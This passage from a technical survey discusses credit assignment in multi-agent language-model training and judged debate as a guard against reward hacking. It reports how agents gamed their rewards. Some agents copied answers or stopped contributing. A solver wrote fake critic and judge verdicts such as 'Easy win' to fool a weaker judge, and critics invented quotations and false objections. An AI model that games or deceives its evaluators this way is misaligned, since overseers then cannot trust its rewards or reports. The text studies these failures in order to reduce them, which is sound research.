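The outcome of a debate does not show which messages produced it. Suppose the three agents in the arithmetic debate go through two rounds. A keeps its answer of 246, and B corrects its answer from 236 to 246 after reading A's working. C, which began with 15,228, copies A's answer without checking it. The agents vote for 246, and under a shared team reward each of them receives 1.

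If GRPO compares this debate with three others on the same question, one right and two wrong, all six messages receive an advantage of +1. Training then makes A's derivation and B's correction more probable, as it should, but also B's faulty multiplication, C's first error and C's copying.

Some of this corrects itself over many debates. A right vote will usually follow an opening answer of 15,228 less often than one of 246, so the average advantage of 15,228 is lower. Copying is harder to correct, because A and B outvote C whatever C writes in the second round. If copying never affects the vote, its average advantage is zero, and what C learns from each batch depends on chance. Suppose C copies in three of the four debates, two of which end in a right vote, and does its own work in the fourth, which ends in a wrong one. Copying then gets a total of +1 and working gets −1, although neither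 affected the vote.

*Free-riding* means collecting the team's reward while contributing little to it. A shared reward discourages free-riding when an agent's work matters, but the signal can be very weak. If C's own work raised the team's accuracy from 70% to 72%, it would take about 1,000 debates with that work and 1,000 without it for the difference to equal its standard error. Rewarding C for its own final answer would not help, because C would also be rewarded for copying a right answer. Copying still harms the team in the long run. If C always copies A, A's answer gets two of the three votes and B's work no longer counts. A majority vote of three independent agents that are each right 60% of the time is right 65% of the time, but if C copies A, the team is right only 60% of the time.

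### Lazy agents

When the reward doesn't clearly favour contributing, a small bias elsewhere in the training may be enough to make an agent stop. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, a system in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns on a mathematics problem. The two agents share one set of weights but have different instructions. ReMA gives every turn the same advantage, computed from the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often wrote nothing or summarised what the planner had written, and the planner did nearly all the work. Zhang and colleagues call an agent that behaves like this reasoning agent a *lazy agent*.

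One test of laziness blocked the model's attention to one message and measured how much its predictions for the next message changed. A small change means the message had little influence. Before training, both agents had considerable influence. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on MATH 500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. An instruction not to give trivial responses raised it to 75.6% but only partly restored the reasoning agent's influence.

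Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to ReMA's training objective, which divides each exchange's contribution by its number of turns. If two exchanges begin identically and both reach the right answer with an advantage of +1, but one takes two turns and the other four, each turn is reinforced with weight 1/2 in the short exchange and 1/4 in the long one. Exchanges with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training, so on this account the objective favoured them.

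The argument is incomplete because the objective enlarges both the rewards and the penalties of short exchanges. Zhang and colleagues add that when both exchanges are wrong, the short one receives the smaller penalty, but with an advantage of −1, their formula gives the short exchange a weight of −1/2 and the long one −1/4. GRPO's advantages average zero on each question, so if short and long exchanges are equally likely to be right, the larger rewards and penalties cancel on average, and dividing by turns can't by itself create a preference for short exchanges. A preference could still arise if short exchanges happened to be right slightly more often at first, and the shared reward would do little to reverse it.

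Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, has three parts. It removes the division by turns. It lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier messages and start again, and rewards a restart if hiding those messages makes a right final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable. It also adds a bonus for influence, based on how much the probability of the next message changes when the model can't see the current one. Because a single measurement is noisy, the method averages over messages with similar meaning from different attempts. The main text reverses the sign of this difference, so with a positive weight it would reward messages for having no influence. This is presumably a notation error, because both agents' influence grew during training.

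Average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks was:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, untrained | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Two agents, ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| One agent, GRPO | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, Dr. MAMR | 58.4% | 62.5% |

With the remedy, the two-agent system went from doing worse than a single trained agent to doing better. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter system with one part missing and tested them on four of the benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.0% when the division by turns was restored, to 43.6% without the influence bonus, and to 47.2% without restarts. Two of the four benchmarks are small, and the 6.7-point drop on AIME 2024 from restoring the division or removing the bonus is a difference of two problems. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show how much each part reduced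 laziness.

A bonus for influence can also reward a debater for misleading its peers. The correctness part of the reward has to outweigh that incentive, as with the truth-blind persuasion rewards described earlier.

### MAPoRL's influence-aware reward

Park and colleagues also reward an answer for what follows it, but they count the correctness of later answers and not the size of their response to it. Let v be the verifier's score for an answer, v̄ the average score of all agents' answers in a given later turn, and γ a discount between 0 and 1. In a debate of T turns, an answer in turn t earns

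R = (v + γ v̄ₜ₊₁ + γ² v̄ₜ₊₂ + … up to turn T) / (1 + γ + γ² + … with the same number of terms)

With two turns, a first answer earns (v + γ v̄₂) / (1 + γ), and a second answer earns its own v. Dividing by 1 + γ keeps rewards from early and late turns on the same scale.

Suppose A opens with 246, which the verifier scores at 0.9, and B opens with 236, which it scores at 0.3. Let γ be 0.5. If B then corrects itself, both second answers score 0.9, so A's first answer earns (0.9 + 0.45) / 1.5 = 0.9 and B's earns (0.3 + 0.45) / 1.5 = 0.5. The rewards in this case and two others are:

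| What happens in turn 2 | A's first answer | B's first answer | A's second answer | B's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B changes to 246 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Neither changes | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A changes to 236 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A's first answer earns more when B accepts it. If answers with clear working convince B more often, they will more often earn 0.9 instead of 0.8, so training can reinforce clear working. However, the reward does not isolate A's influence within a single debate, because every agent's first answer receives the same share of the later scores. B's wrong first answer therefore also gains 0.1 when B corrects it.

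This reward would give C, the copying agent, a reason to work on the problem in its first turn, because the verifier's low score for 15,228 would reduce the reward for C's first answer. But in the last turn, only C's own score counts, and a copied 246 may receive as much reward as a derived one.

### MADA-RL's critic advantage

In *MADA-RL*, generators answer first and critics then revise, so training can treat the two roles separately. The method starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and trains three generators and three critics, each with its own adapter. The generators train first, alone, with GRPO. Each receives

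2 × correctness + length reward

where correctness is 1 or 0. The length reward runs from +0.5 for the shortest of the four responses in a group to −0.5 for the longest, and a wrong response can't earn a positive one.

The trained generators then answer the training questions, and their answers go into the critics' prompts. A critic's reward has the same form as a generator's, but its advantage does not use the average of its own group. Instead,

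critic advantage = critic's reward − 2 × share of the generators that were right

Without the length reward, the advantages are:

| Generators right | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | +2 | 0 |
| One of three | +1.33 | −0.67 |
| All three | 0 | −2 |

A critic appears to get the most reward when it is right and every generator is wrong, and none when it repeats an answer that every generator got right. The paper calls this a counterfactual advantage and presents it as an incentive to improve on the generators instead of imitating them.

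That interpretation doesn't hold for the average update. The generators' answers are already in the prompt when the critic writes, so the subtracted number is the same whatever the critic does. Suppose a critic has probability p of being right on a given prompt. In a simple policy-gradient update, a right response with advantage A changes the log-odds of being right by an amount proportional to (1 − p)A, and a wrong one changes them by an amount proportional to −pA. The average change is therefore proportional to

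p(1 − p) × (advantage if right − advantage if wrong)

The difference in the brackets is 2 in every row of the table, so if p is 0.5, the average push towards the right answer is 0.5 whether none, one or all of the generators were right. In the first row, the push comes entirely from reinforcing right responses, and in the last, from discouraging wrong ones.

The general result is a standard one. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, prove it for teams of language models. For any number b that doesn't depend on the agent's response,

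average of b × ∇log π(response) = b × ∇(sum of all response probabilities) = b × ∇1 = 0

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Subtracting b from the reward therefore changes the noise in the update but not its average.

The same reasoning applies to MAPoRL's correction bonus, α × (c after − c before). When an agent revises, its earlier answer is already in the prompt, so c before is fixed. On average, the bonus adds α to the reward for a correct revision. It can favour particular situations only if α depends on the debate so far, as it does when α₀ and α₁ differ. Similarly, multiplying a critic's reward by the generators' error rate would make the critic learn more from questions they got wrong, but subtracting their accuracy from its reward would not.

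### What could explain better critics

The new advantage could still affect training in three ways.

Using the generators' accuracy as the baseline for a critic's reward may reduce the noise in the critic's updates. Li and colleagues show that the best baseline is an average of the reward that gives more weight to responses with larger gradients. The generators' accuracy might be a reasonable approximation, since a critic is usually right when all three generators are. But standard GRPO already subtracts the average reward of the critic's own four responses, and it's unclear which baseline makes the updates less noisy. *MADA-RL* lists the effect on gradient variance as an open question.

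Clipping could also make the baseline affect the average update. *MADA-RL* keeps PPO's 20% limit on probability changes, which restricts increases for responses with positive advantages and decreases for those with negative advantages. Moving the baseline changes which responses have positive advantages, and therefore which limit applies to them. The size and direction of the effect depend on how far the policy moves between batches.

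The third difference is that the new formula omits standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For correctness alone and large groups, the average strength of a question's training signal is proportional to p(1 − p) without the division and to √(p(1 − p)) with it, where p is the critic's probability of being right. A question that the critic gets right 10% of the time therefore has 36% of the influence of one it gets right half the time under the new formula, but 60% under standard GRPO. This reduces the influence of hard questions, where the generators are most likely to need correcting. Dropping the division also weakens the pressure to be brief. When all four responses are right, their rewards differ only because of length, and standard GRPO scales those small differences up to the same scale as differences in correctness. Critics trained with the new formula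 may have more freedom to check an answer at length.

*MADA-RL* tests the combined effect of these changes by comparing critics trained with the standard GRPO advantage to critics trained with the new one. The team's average accuracy was 41.1% with the standard advantage and 41.9% with the new one. Over ten random seeds for generating answers, the difference of 0.8 points has a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 1.8 and a p-value of 0.095. The paper describes this result as inconclusive and relies more on the *critic improvement rate*, the share of questions on which the critics correct the generators' consensus. The rate was 19.6% for *MADA-RL*, 18.5% for the original model in all six roles, and between 16.9% and 19.3% for other models trained from the original.

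This rate doesn't isolate the effect of the new advantage, because the other teams also had different generators, and better generators leave fewer mistakes to correct. DeepScaleR, the most accurate model in the comparison, had the lowest improvement rate, and Open-RS2, the least accurate, had the second highest. Comparing critics trained with the new advantage to critics trained with standard GRPO, using the same generators, would be more informative, but *MADA-RL* gives no improvement rate for the standard GRPO critics.

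It also leaves out how often critics replaced right answers with wrong ones. The generators alone averaged 36.7%, so correcting 19.6% of questions with no new mistakes would have brought the team to about 56%. The team reached only 41.9%, so the critics probably replaced a right answer with a wrong one on about one question in seven, although the two measures may count questions slightly differently. The same calculation gives a similar figure for the original model. Training may have improved the critics, but these results don't show that the new advantage was the reason.

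### Leaving out an agent

A more direct way to find out what an agent contributed is to run the team without it. Records of ordinary runs can't show this. *Learning What to Skip* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for fixed teams of untrained agents by describing two situations that produce identical records, even though omitting a component never matters in one and sometimes ruins the answer in the other. In the paper, an agent's usefulness also depended on what the others had already written. A checking agent, for example, could repair an answer, leave it alone or damage it.

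The method of Li and colleagues, Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization (CCPO), makes such a comparison during training. A Thinker writes some reasoning and a Solver uses it to answer. For every joint attempt, the Solver also answers once without the Thinker's message. The Thinker's credit is

Δ = reward of the pair − reward of the Solver alone

If a right answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, the Thinker's credit, Δ, is +1 when the pair is right and the Solver alone is wrong, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 when the outcomes match. The method then scales Δ using its recent average and spread, compresses extreme values, and compares the result with those from other attempts at the same question.

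Without the Solver, there would be no answer to score, so the Solver instead receives a mixture of the joint and solo rewards. The joint reward gets more weight if the Thinker has been helpful recently.

With four attempts per question, the extra solo answers raise the number of generated messages from eight to twelve. Li and colleagues compared CCPO with a shared reward, using GRPO for both:

| Base model | MATH 500, shared | MATH 500, CCPO | AMC 2023, shared | AMC 2023, CCPO |
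|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B base | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

CCPO did better on MATH 500 with all four models, but only by one to two points. Each result comes from a single run, and a score on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points. The differences were larger on the AMC, another American mathematics competition, but that test has far fewer problems. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO, and a different 7-billion-parameter model, CCPO scored lower on MATH 500 than the shared reward did, at 84.4% compared with 87.0%.

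It's also unclear why CCPO's credit for the Thinker should help. The Solver's solo answer doesn't depend on the Thinker's message, so subtracting its reward leaves the average update unchanged, as Li and colleagues prove. They also show that this can reduce noise compared with subtracting nothing, but GRPO already subtracts the average reward for the question, and each solo answer then adds noise of its own. If the pair and the lone Solver are each right half the time, the variance of the Thinker's credit rises from 0.25 to 0.5, while the average gap between a helpful message and an unhelpful one stays the same. Averaging the solo rewards first would reduce this noise, but GRPO's subtraction would then cancel that average. Any gain probably comes from the Solver's separate reward or from the additional scaling steps.

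Li and colleagues propose SEPO, in which the agents rate themselves and each other. The ratings adjust a reward of +1 or −1 by at most 0.2, so a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. SEPO takes less compute because it needs no solo runs, and on MATH 500 it matched the shared reward with the model on which CCPO fell behind. Its weakness is that agents can learn to give generous ratings.

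### Replacing one message

Removing an agent compares its message with silence, but training requires knowing which of the agent's possible messages is best. C3, a method Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) present in *The Trace Is the State*, compares each message with others that the same agent might have written. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* surveyed 84 works up to May 2026 and found no other method that explicitly estimates the counterfactual value of a single message.

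C3 works as follows.

1. It runs the team and records everything that each agent reads and writes.
2. It returns to a chosen message, keeps the transcript before it, and has the same agent write n alternatives.
3. It continues the run c times from each alternative and averages the final rewards.
4. Each alternative's advantage is its own average minus the average of the others.

Suppose C3 returns to A's first answer in the arithmetic debate and samples four alternatives, with four continuations each:

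| A's first answer | Right votes out of four | Average of the others | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 246 with clear working | 4 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| 246 without working | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 236 | 1 | 0.58 | −0.33 |
| 15,228 | 1 | 0.58 | −0.33 |

The two messages that contain 246 receive different credit because one of them helps B find its mistake. A reward based only on A's own answer would not reflect this difference.

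C3 gives every alternative for C's second message an advantage of zero, because A and B have already settled on 246 and the vote is right whatever C writes. It therefore no longer reinforces copying by accident, but it doesn't discourage copying either. Discouraging it would require a different reward, such as one that also scores C's independent first answer.

Chen and colleagues prove that these estimates are right on average if the transcript contains everything that affects later messages. This condition holds for a debate conducted entirely in text, but could fail if agents used tools that change something outside the transcript. They also show that removing an agent gives its peers a prompt they would not normally see. This shifts the credit of all the agent's alternatives by the same amount, which preserves their ranking but makes comparisons between agents unreliable.

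A shared team reward is also right on average, so the advantage of C3 is that it reduces noise. With n alternatives and B continuations in total from one point in the debate, the variance of an advantage due to chance is

σ² × n² / (B × (n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the reward after a given message. For the example above, n is 4 and B is 16, so the variance is σ²/3. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. In tests on six kinds of team, the measured variance was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted value.

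Larger teams are difficult because the choice of an early message often makes little difference to the result. Chen and colleagues measured this by splitting each alternative's continuations into halves and checking whether the alternatives ranked in the same order in both halves. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement between the halves, and 0 means none. All the figures are for a team's opening message, with four alternatives and four continuations of each.

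| Team | Agreement between halves | Real variance between messages | Variance from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, one turn each | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Chain of three agents | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Chain of five agents | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Chain of ten agents | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

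With ten agents, the ranking is essentially random. The first agent only restates the problem, so its alternatives hardly differ in value. The two alternating agents are closest to a debate, and the estimates for them remain moderately reliable.

A learned value function is the usual substitute for running the continuations. Chen and colleagues trained one on the same data to score each alternative message, and compared both methods with a reference based on 16 new continuations per message. In the two-agent chain, C3's ranking from four continuations correlated with the reference at 0.69, and the value function's at 0.29. Two such references correlated with each other at 0.73, so C3 was close to the best possible result. With four times as much training data, the value function still did worse than C3.

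The next experiment used a two-agent team trained from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, in which a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor solves the problem. With a limit of 512 tokens per message, C3 reached 82.8% on MATH 500 over five training runs, compared with 74.5% for the shared-reward method of Liu, Liang and colleagues and 69.3% for multi-agent PPO with a value function.

Much of that difference may come from how well each method taught the agents to finish within the token limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained model scored 88.5%, and C3 raised this to only 89.5%. Averaged over four benchmarks, the scores were 63.0% for the untrained model, 64.2% for multi-agent PPO and 65.3% for C3, with one trained model per method. Better credit assignment still seems to help, but by much less than the first comparison suggests.

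C3 also used fewer tokens in these experiments. It generated two plans for each question and four solutions to each plan, or 10 messages in total, where eight separate runs would have needed 16. The four solutions served both to evaluate the plan and as alternatives to one another. Under the longer limit, training used 120 million tokens with C3, 192 million with multi-agent PPO and 214 million with the shared reward.

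A debate among several agents would lose this saving if C3 evaluated every message separately. With three agents, two rounds, four alternatives per message and four continuations per alternative, evaluating a first-round message requires 4 alternatives and 16 × 3 = 48 second-round replies. Evaluating a second-round message requires only 4 alternatives, because the vote follows immediately. The total is 3 × 52 + 3 × 4 = 168 messages per question, as many as in 28 complete debates. Sharing continuations between messages, or evaluating only a random sample of messages, would reduce this total.

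## Rewards from a judge when there is no answer key

All these methods of dividing credit need an answer key or a trained verifier, and for many tasks neither exists. A blog post by the *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* team points out that even programming is only partly checkable. Tests can show that code works but not that it will be easy to maintain, and an agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to alter them. Writing and open-ended research are even less checkable. People could rate the work, but a single attempt by an agent can run to millions of tokens, which is too much to read during training.

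When a task has no answer key, developers can use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another language model judges each attempt and its verdict becomes the reward. But persuading the judge is often easier than doing the task. Judged debate adds a critic that is rewarded for exposing mistakes, which should reduce the reward for persuading the judge without doing the task.

### How votes become rewards

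Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* in August 2026. In their version of judged debate, a solver writes a solution that ends in a final answer, and a critic reads the solution and argues against it. The judge then reads the question and both texts and votes on whether the final answer is right. It votes eight times independently, and the rewards are

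solver's reward = votes for the solver / 8

critic's reward = 1 − solver's reward

Suppose the solver answers 236 in the arithmetic example and the critic objects that 15 × 21 is 315. If two of the eight votes are still for 236, the solver earns 0.25 and the critic earns 0.75. The average of eight votes is a steadier reward than a single vote, which could only be 0 or 1.

As in the 2018 proposal, the trained solver would answer without debating. The post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* therefore compares the critic to a determined defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the facts. On this view, the critic may even lie, as long as the solver learns to answer correctly. The main measure of success is the solver's accuracy, whereas earlier research mostly measured the judge's accuracy.

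That earlier research includes work by Arnesen and colleagues (2024), who trained a debater through self-play. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model defended assigned answers to questions about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate. The researchers trained the model on pairs of speeches, using a variant of DPO that accounted for how much better one speech was than the other. For example, expected confidences of 0.7 and 0.5 became an 80% preference for the first speech.

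The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated transcripts. Training a lone persuader produced no such gain. However, the debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading arguments from two persuaders that never saw each other's. The experiment assigned the answers that the models argued for, so it could not show whether training makes a model choose better answers.

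### Debate training against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues let the solver choose its own answer. They trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both solver and critic on problems similar to those in the AIME. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose parameters stayed fixed. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out validation problems. The solver started slightly below that and soon passed it. The researchers had the right answers, but in the debate runs they used them only to measure results.

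Each training example updates one randomly chosen turn of the debate. As in C3, the method compares several versions of that turn, all following the same transcript. A critique of a correct solution is therefore compared with other critiques of the same solution, so the difficulty of attacking that solution does not lower the critique's advantage.

For comparison, the researchers trained one copy of the solver with the same judge but no critic, and another with a true correctness reward. In the run without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. With debate, accuracy rose more slowly, then held steady from about 40% of the way through training. The rise was slower partly because the debate run used a lower learning rate and gave half of each batch to the critic.

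The solver's peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the correctness reward. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

The 2.1-point gain is better established than the estimate that debate recovered 45% of the gap. The gain comes from four debate runs and three runs without a critic, but the 45% also depends on the peak reached with correctness rewards, which was measured in a single run. The 95% interval for that peak extends down to about 75.9%. If the true peak were that low, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. If it were the same distance above the estimate, debate would have recovered about one-third. Kenton and colleagues add that their statistics are overconfident because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent.

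Comparing peaks also favours the run without a critic, because its best point came early and a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop. Training past that point would produce a worse solver, while debate would keep most of its gain. Kenton and colleagues consider debate's stability more important than the other run's higher peak.

Simpler changes to the judging did not help. In one test, the judge compared two solutions instead of rating one, and the solver learned to exploit the judge faster. In another, the solver had to write short numbered steps, and its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

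### Measuring whether the judge still works

A rising reward can mean better solutions or a more easily fooled judge. To separate these, Kenton and colleagues track how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is correct, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right.

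Suppose the solver gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, both before and after it learns to write more persuasively:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.70 | 80% | 0.52 |
| After | 68 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 0.93 | 73% | 0.25 |

The reward has risen by a third, but the solver is no better at mathematics. The judge now accepts nearly every answer, and its accuracy has fallen only slightly because most answers are right. Its MCC shows the problem more clearly, having fallen by half.

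Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in MCC during training. This definition is imperfect because MCC also depends on how often the solver is right. If the judge in the first row kept the same error rates while the solver's accuracy rose to 90%, MCC would fall to about 0.40 without any hacking. In the run without a critic, however, MCC and the solver's accuracy both fell while the reward rose, which is hard to explain except as reward hacking. With debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer.

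### What the solver and critic learned

Without a critic, the solver learned to write the judge's reasoning for the judge. In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a pile one at a time, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 was typed before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 always arrives next and is typed first, which leaves only the choice of which of the first seven letters remain, so it answered 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 might have been typed in the morning, or might arrive after the secretary has worked through part of the pile. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704.

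The solver then added made-up comments from a critic and a judge, including "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win". Bob is the critic's name in the prompts, although this run had no critic. The real judge accepted 128. Kenton and colleagues report that this kind of impersonation appeared in about 90% of responses by 30% of the way through training. The real judge's written analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

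In debate, the solver did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned some useful behaviour. In one problem, the solver treated a necessary condition for a cubic equation to have three real roots as sufficient. The critic objected that the equation has only one real root at the value the solver chose, and the judge correctly rejected the answer.

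The critic also learned to quibble over wording and to use bold type and capitals. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favoured attacking them, and critics trained with and without this instruction ended up behaving the same way. In preliminary runs without a length limit on critiques, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, so the main results depend on a word limit.

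Persuasive skill also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. With the correctness reward, the solver's reward was much higher on training problems than on validation problems. With the judge's reward, the difference was small, even when Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach the solver to fool it on many others.

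### A weaker judge and a dishonest solver

Kenton and colleagues expected debate to matter more when the judge could not solve problems itself. They tested this by turning off the judge's hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. They also added a version in which the solver replies to the critic before the judge votes.

The weakened judge maintained its MCC longest in debates with a reply, less long in debates without one, and for the shortest time when there was no critic. The solver's accuracy was likewise highest with a reply and lowest with no critic. With a reply, the solver was almost as accurate as in ordinary debate with the normal judge. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's but declined at about the same rate, so the rate of decline may matter more than the level. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a reply had made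 no difference, because that judge's verdicts already stayed reliable without it. The debates themselves were poor. Critics invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver replied with accusations in capital letters.

Another test used a prompt instructing the solver to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Accuracy began much lower than with the normal prompt but recovered during training to about the same peak. By the end, the solver ignored the instruction and solved the problems. Debate still had its usual advantage over training without a critic.

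The recovery also happened without a critic, so it was not due to debate. As long as the judge catches some mistakes, a wrong answer earns less than a right one, and training gradually overrides a prompt that lowers the reward. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, acknowledging that a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be much harder to correct.

They also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. Training did not stop the critic from inventing errors or the judge from believing them, yet the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as with normally prompted players.

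### Rewarding the critic for the truth

Perhaps the critic attacked correct solutions because it could not tell which ones were correct. To test this, Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and trained only the critic, this time with the answer key. When they rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well on new problems. It learned only slowly when they instead rewarded it for the judge reaching the correct verdict.

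The rewards in these two versions are not directly comparable, but the results suggest that the critic had more trouble convincing the judge than recognising the truth. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be noisy or may rarely change its verdict. Either would weaken the training signal. Suppose a better critique raises the chance that each vote is correct from 50% to 55%. The expected reward rises by 0.05, but the average of eight votes typically varies by about 0.18 by chance, so the critic would need many comparisons to learn that the critique was better.

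This reward would encourage more honesty than the one in ordinary debate, because a critic could also earn it by supporting a correct solution. But it needs an answer key, so developers could use it only on checkable tasks and would have to hope the critic's honesty carried over to other tasks.

### When the critic learns spurious attacks

The judge did much worse in the other mathematics experiment mentioned earlier, where the critic learned to raise spurious objections. The critic criticized correct solutions in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more of them.

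The solver still became more accurate, which is possible because an answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with those of the other answers. Suppose two right answers would earn 0.9 each without the critic and two wrong ones 0.3 each. If the critic's attacks lower these rewards to 0.5 and 0.1, the right answers still have positive advantages and the wrong ones negative. The solver stops learning only when the attacks leave every answer with the same reward.

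Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the task and the model. The other experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of the MATH dataset problems it was given, and the judge was already good at recognising right answers. The researchers limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement, an artificial restriction that Kenton and colleagues attribute to the easy task. Their own solver had harder problems and still had to learn both to solve them and to criticise solutions. They also updated all the model's parameters.

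These differences may matter, but they can't be the whole explanation. In their own preliminary runs with the more capable model and the harder problems, but without a word limit on critiques, the critic also learned to exploit the judge, and accuracy collapsed. The limit could therefore account for much of the contrast. Varying the limit and the problem difficulty separately would settle whether it does.

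### Does the critic have to learn?

If training the critic causes so much trouble, a developer might prefer to train only the solver. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, examined this in 2026 using a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. A judge scored every combination. Without updating either model, the researchers could then calculate what would happen if the solver submitted the best of n solutions and the critic submitted the best of m critiques.

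If the N solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (N) by the judge's score, the best of n random draws is the solution of rank k with probability

(k / N)ⁿ − ((k − 1) / N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top one is chosen about 18% of the time when there are 10 draws, compared with 2% when there is one. Increasing n, the number of draws, therefore simulates stronger training towards whatever the judge prefers.

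The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning turned off, and the tasks were programming problems, formal proofs and visual puzzles. On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made the solver win more often but answer less accurately. Adding a critic that was only prompted reversed this, and it also improved accuracy on the proofs. Choosing better critiques then made almost no difference on any task. Adding a reply to the critique raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Choosing better replies made almost no further difference.

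Suppose the judge gives 236 a score of 0.7 and 246 a score of 0.6 without any critique. An ordinary critique might lower these scores to 0.3 and 0.5, and the best available critique might lower them to 0.1 and 0.4. The solver submits 246 instead of 236 after either critique, so the best critique is no more useful here than the ordinary one.

Arcadia Alignment calls its results on improving the critic inconclusive. The main tests used only 28 questions, and the estimates get noisier as selection gets stricter, so the tests could have missed a small benefit. Picking the best of ten responses also can't reproduce a trick that a model learns on one question and uses on thousands of others.

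Kenton and colleagues found some contrary evidence. In preliminary experiments, training with a fixed critic gave results about the same as or worse than training with no critic, and they conclude that the solver and critic must train together. The two findings may be compatible. A fixed critic and a fixed judge together amount to a fixed source of reward, and a long training run gives the solver time to find arguments that neither handles well. Best-of-ten selection may stop before that point. But they report these preliminary experiments in only one sentence, so this evidence doesn't settle the matter either.

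### When a critic can help a judge

A critic, trained or not, is useful only if it helps the judge reach better verdicts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) identify two conditions for this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, without training any of them. Both conditions held for the three pairs that debate helped, and neither held for the other two.

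The judges in the successful pairs did their own checking in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. Those in the unsuccessful pairs did so in 61% to 82% without a critic and 16% to 53% with one. Having a critic apparently led these judges to check less. Because the evidence comes from only five pairs, the two conditions are a plausible hypothesis, and more capable judges may simply do better in several ways at once.

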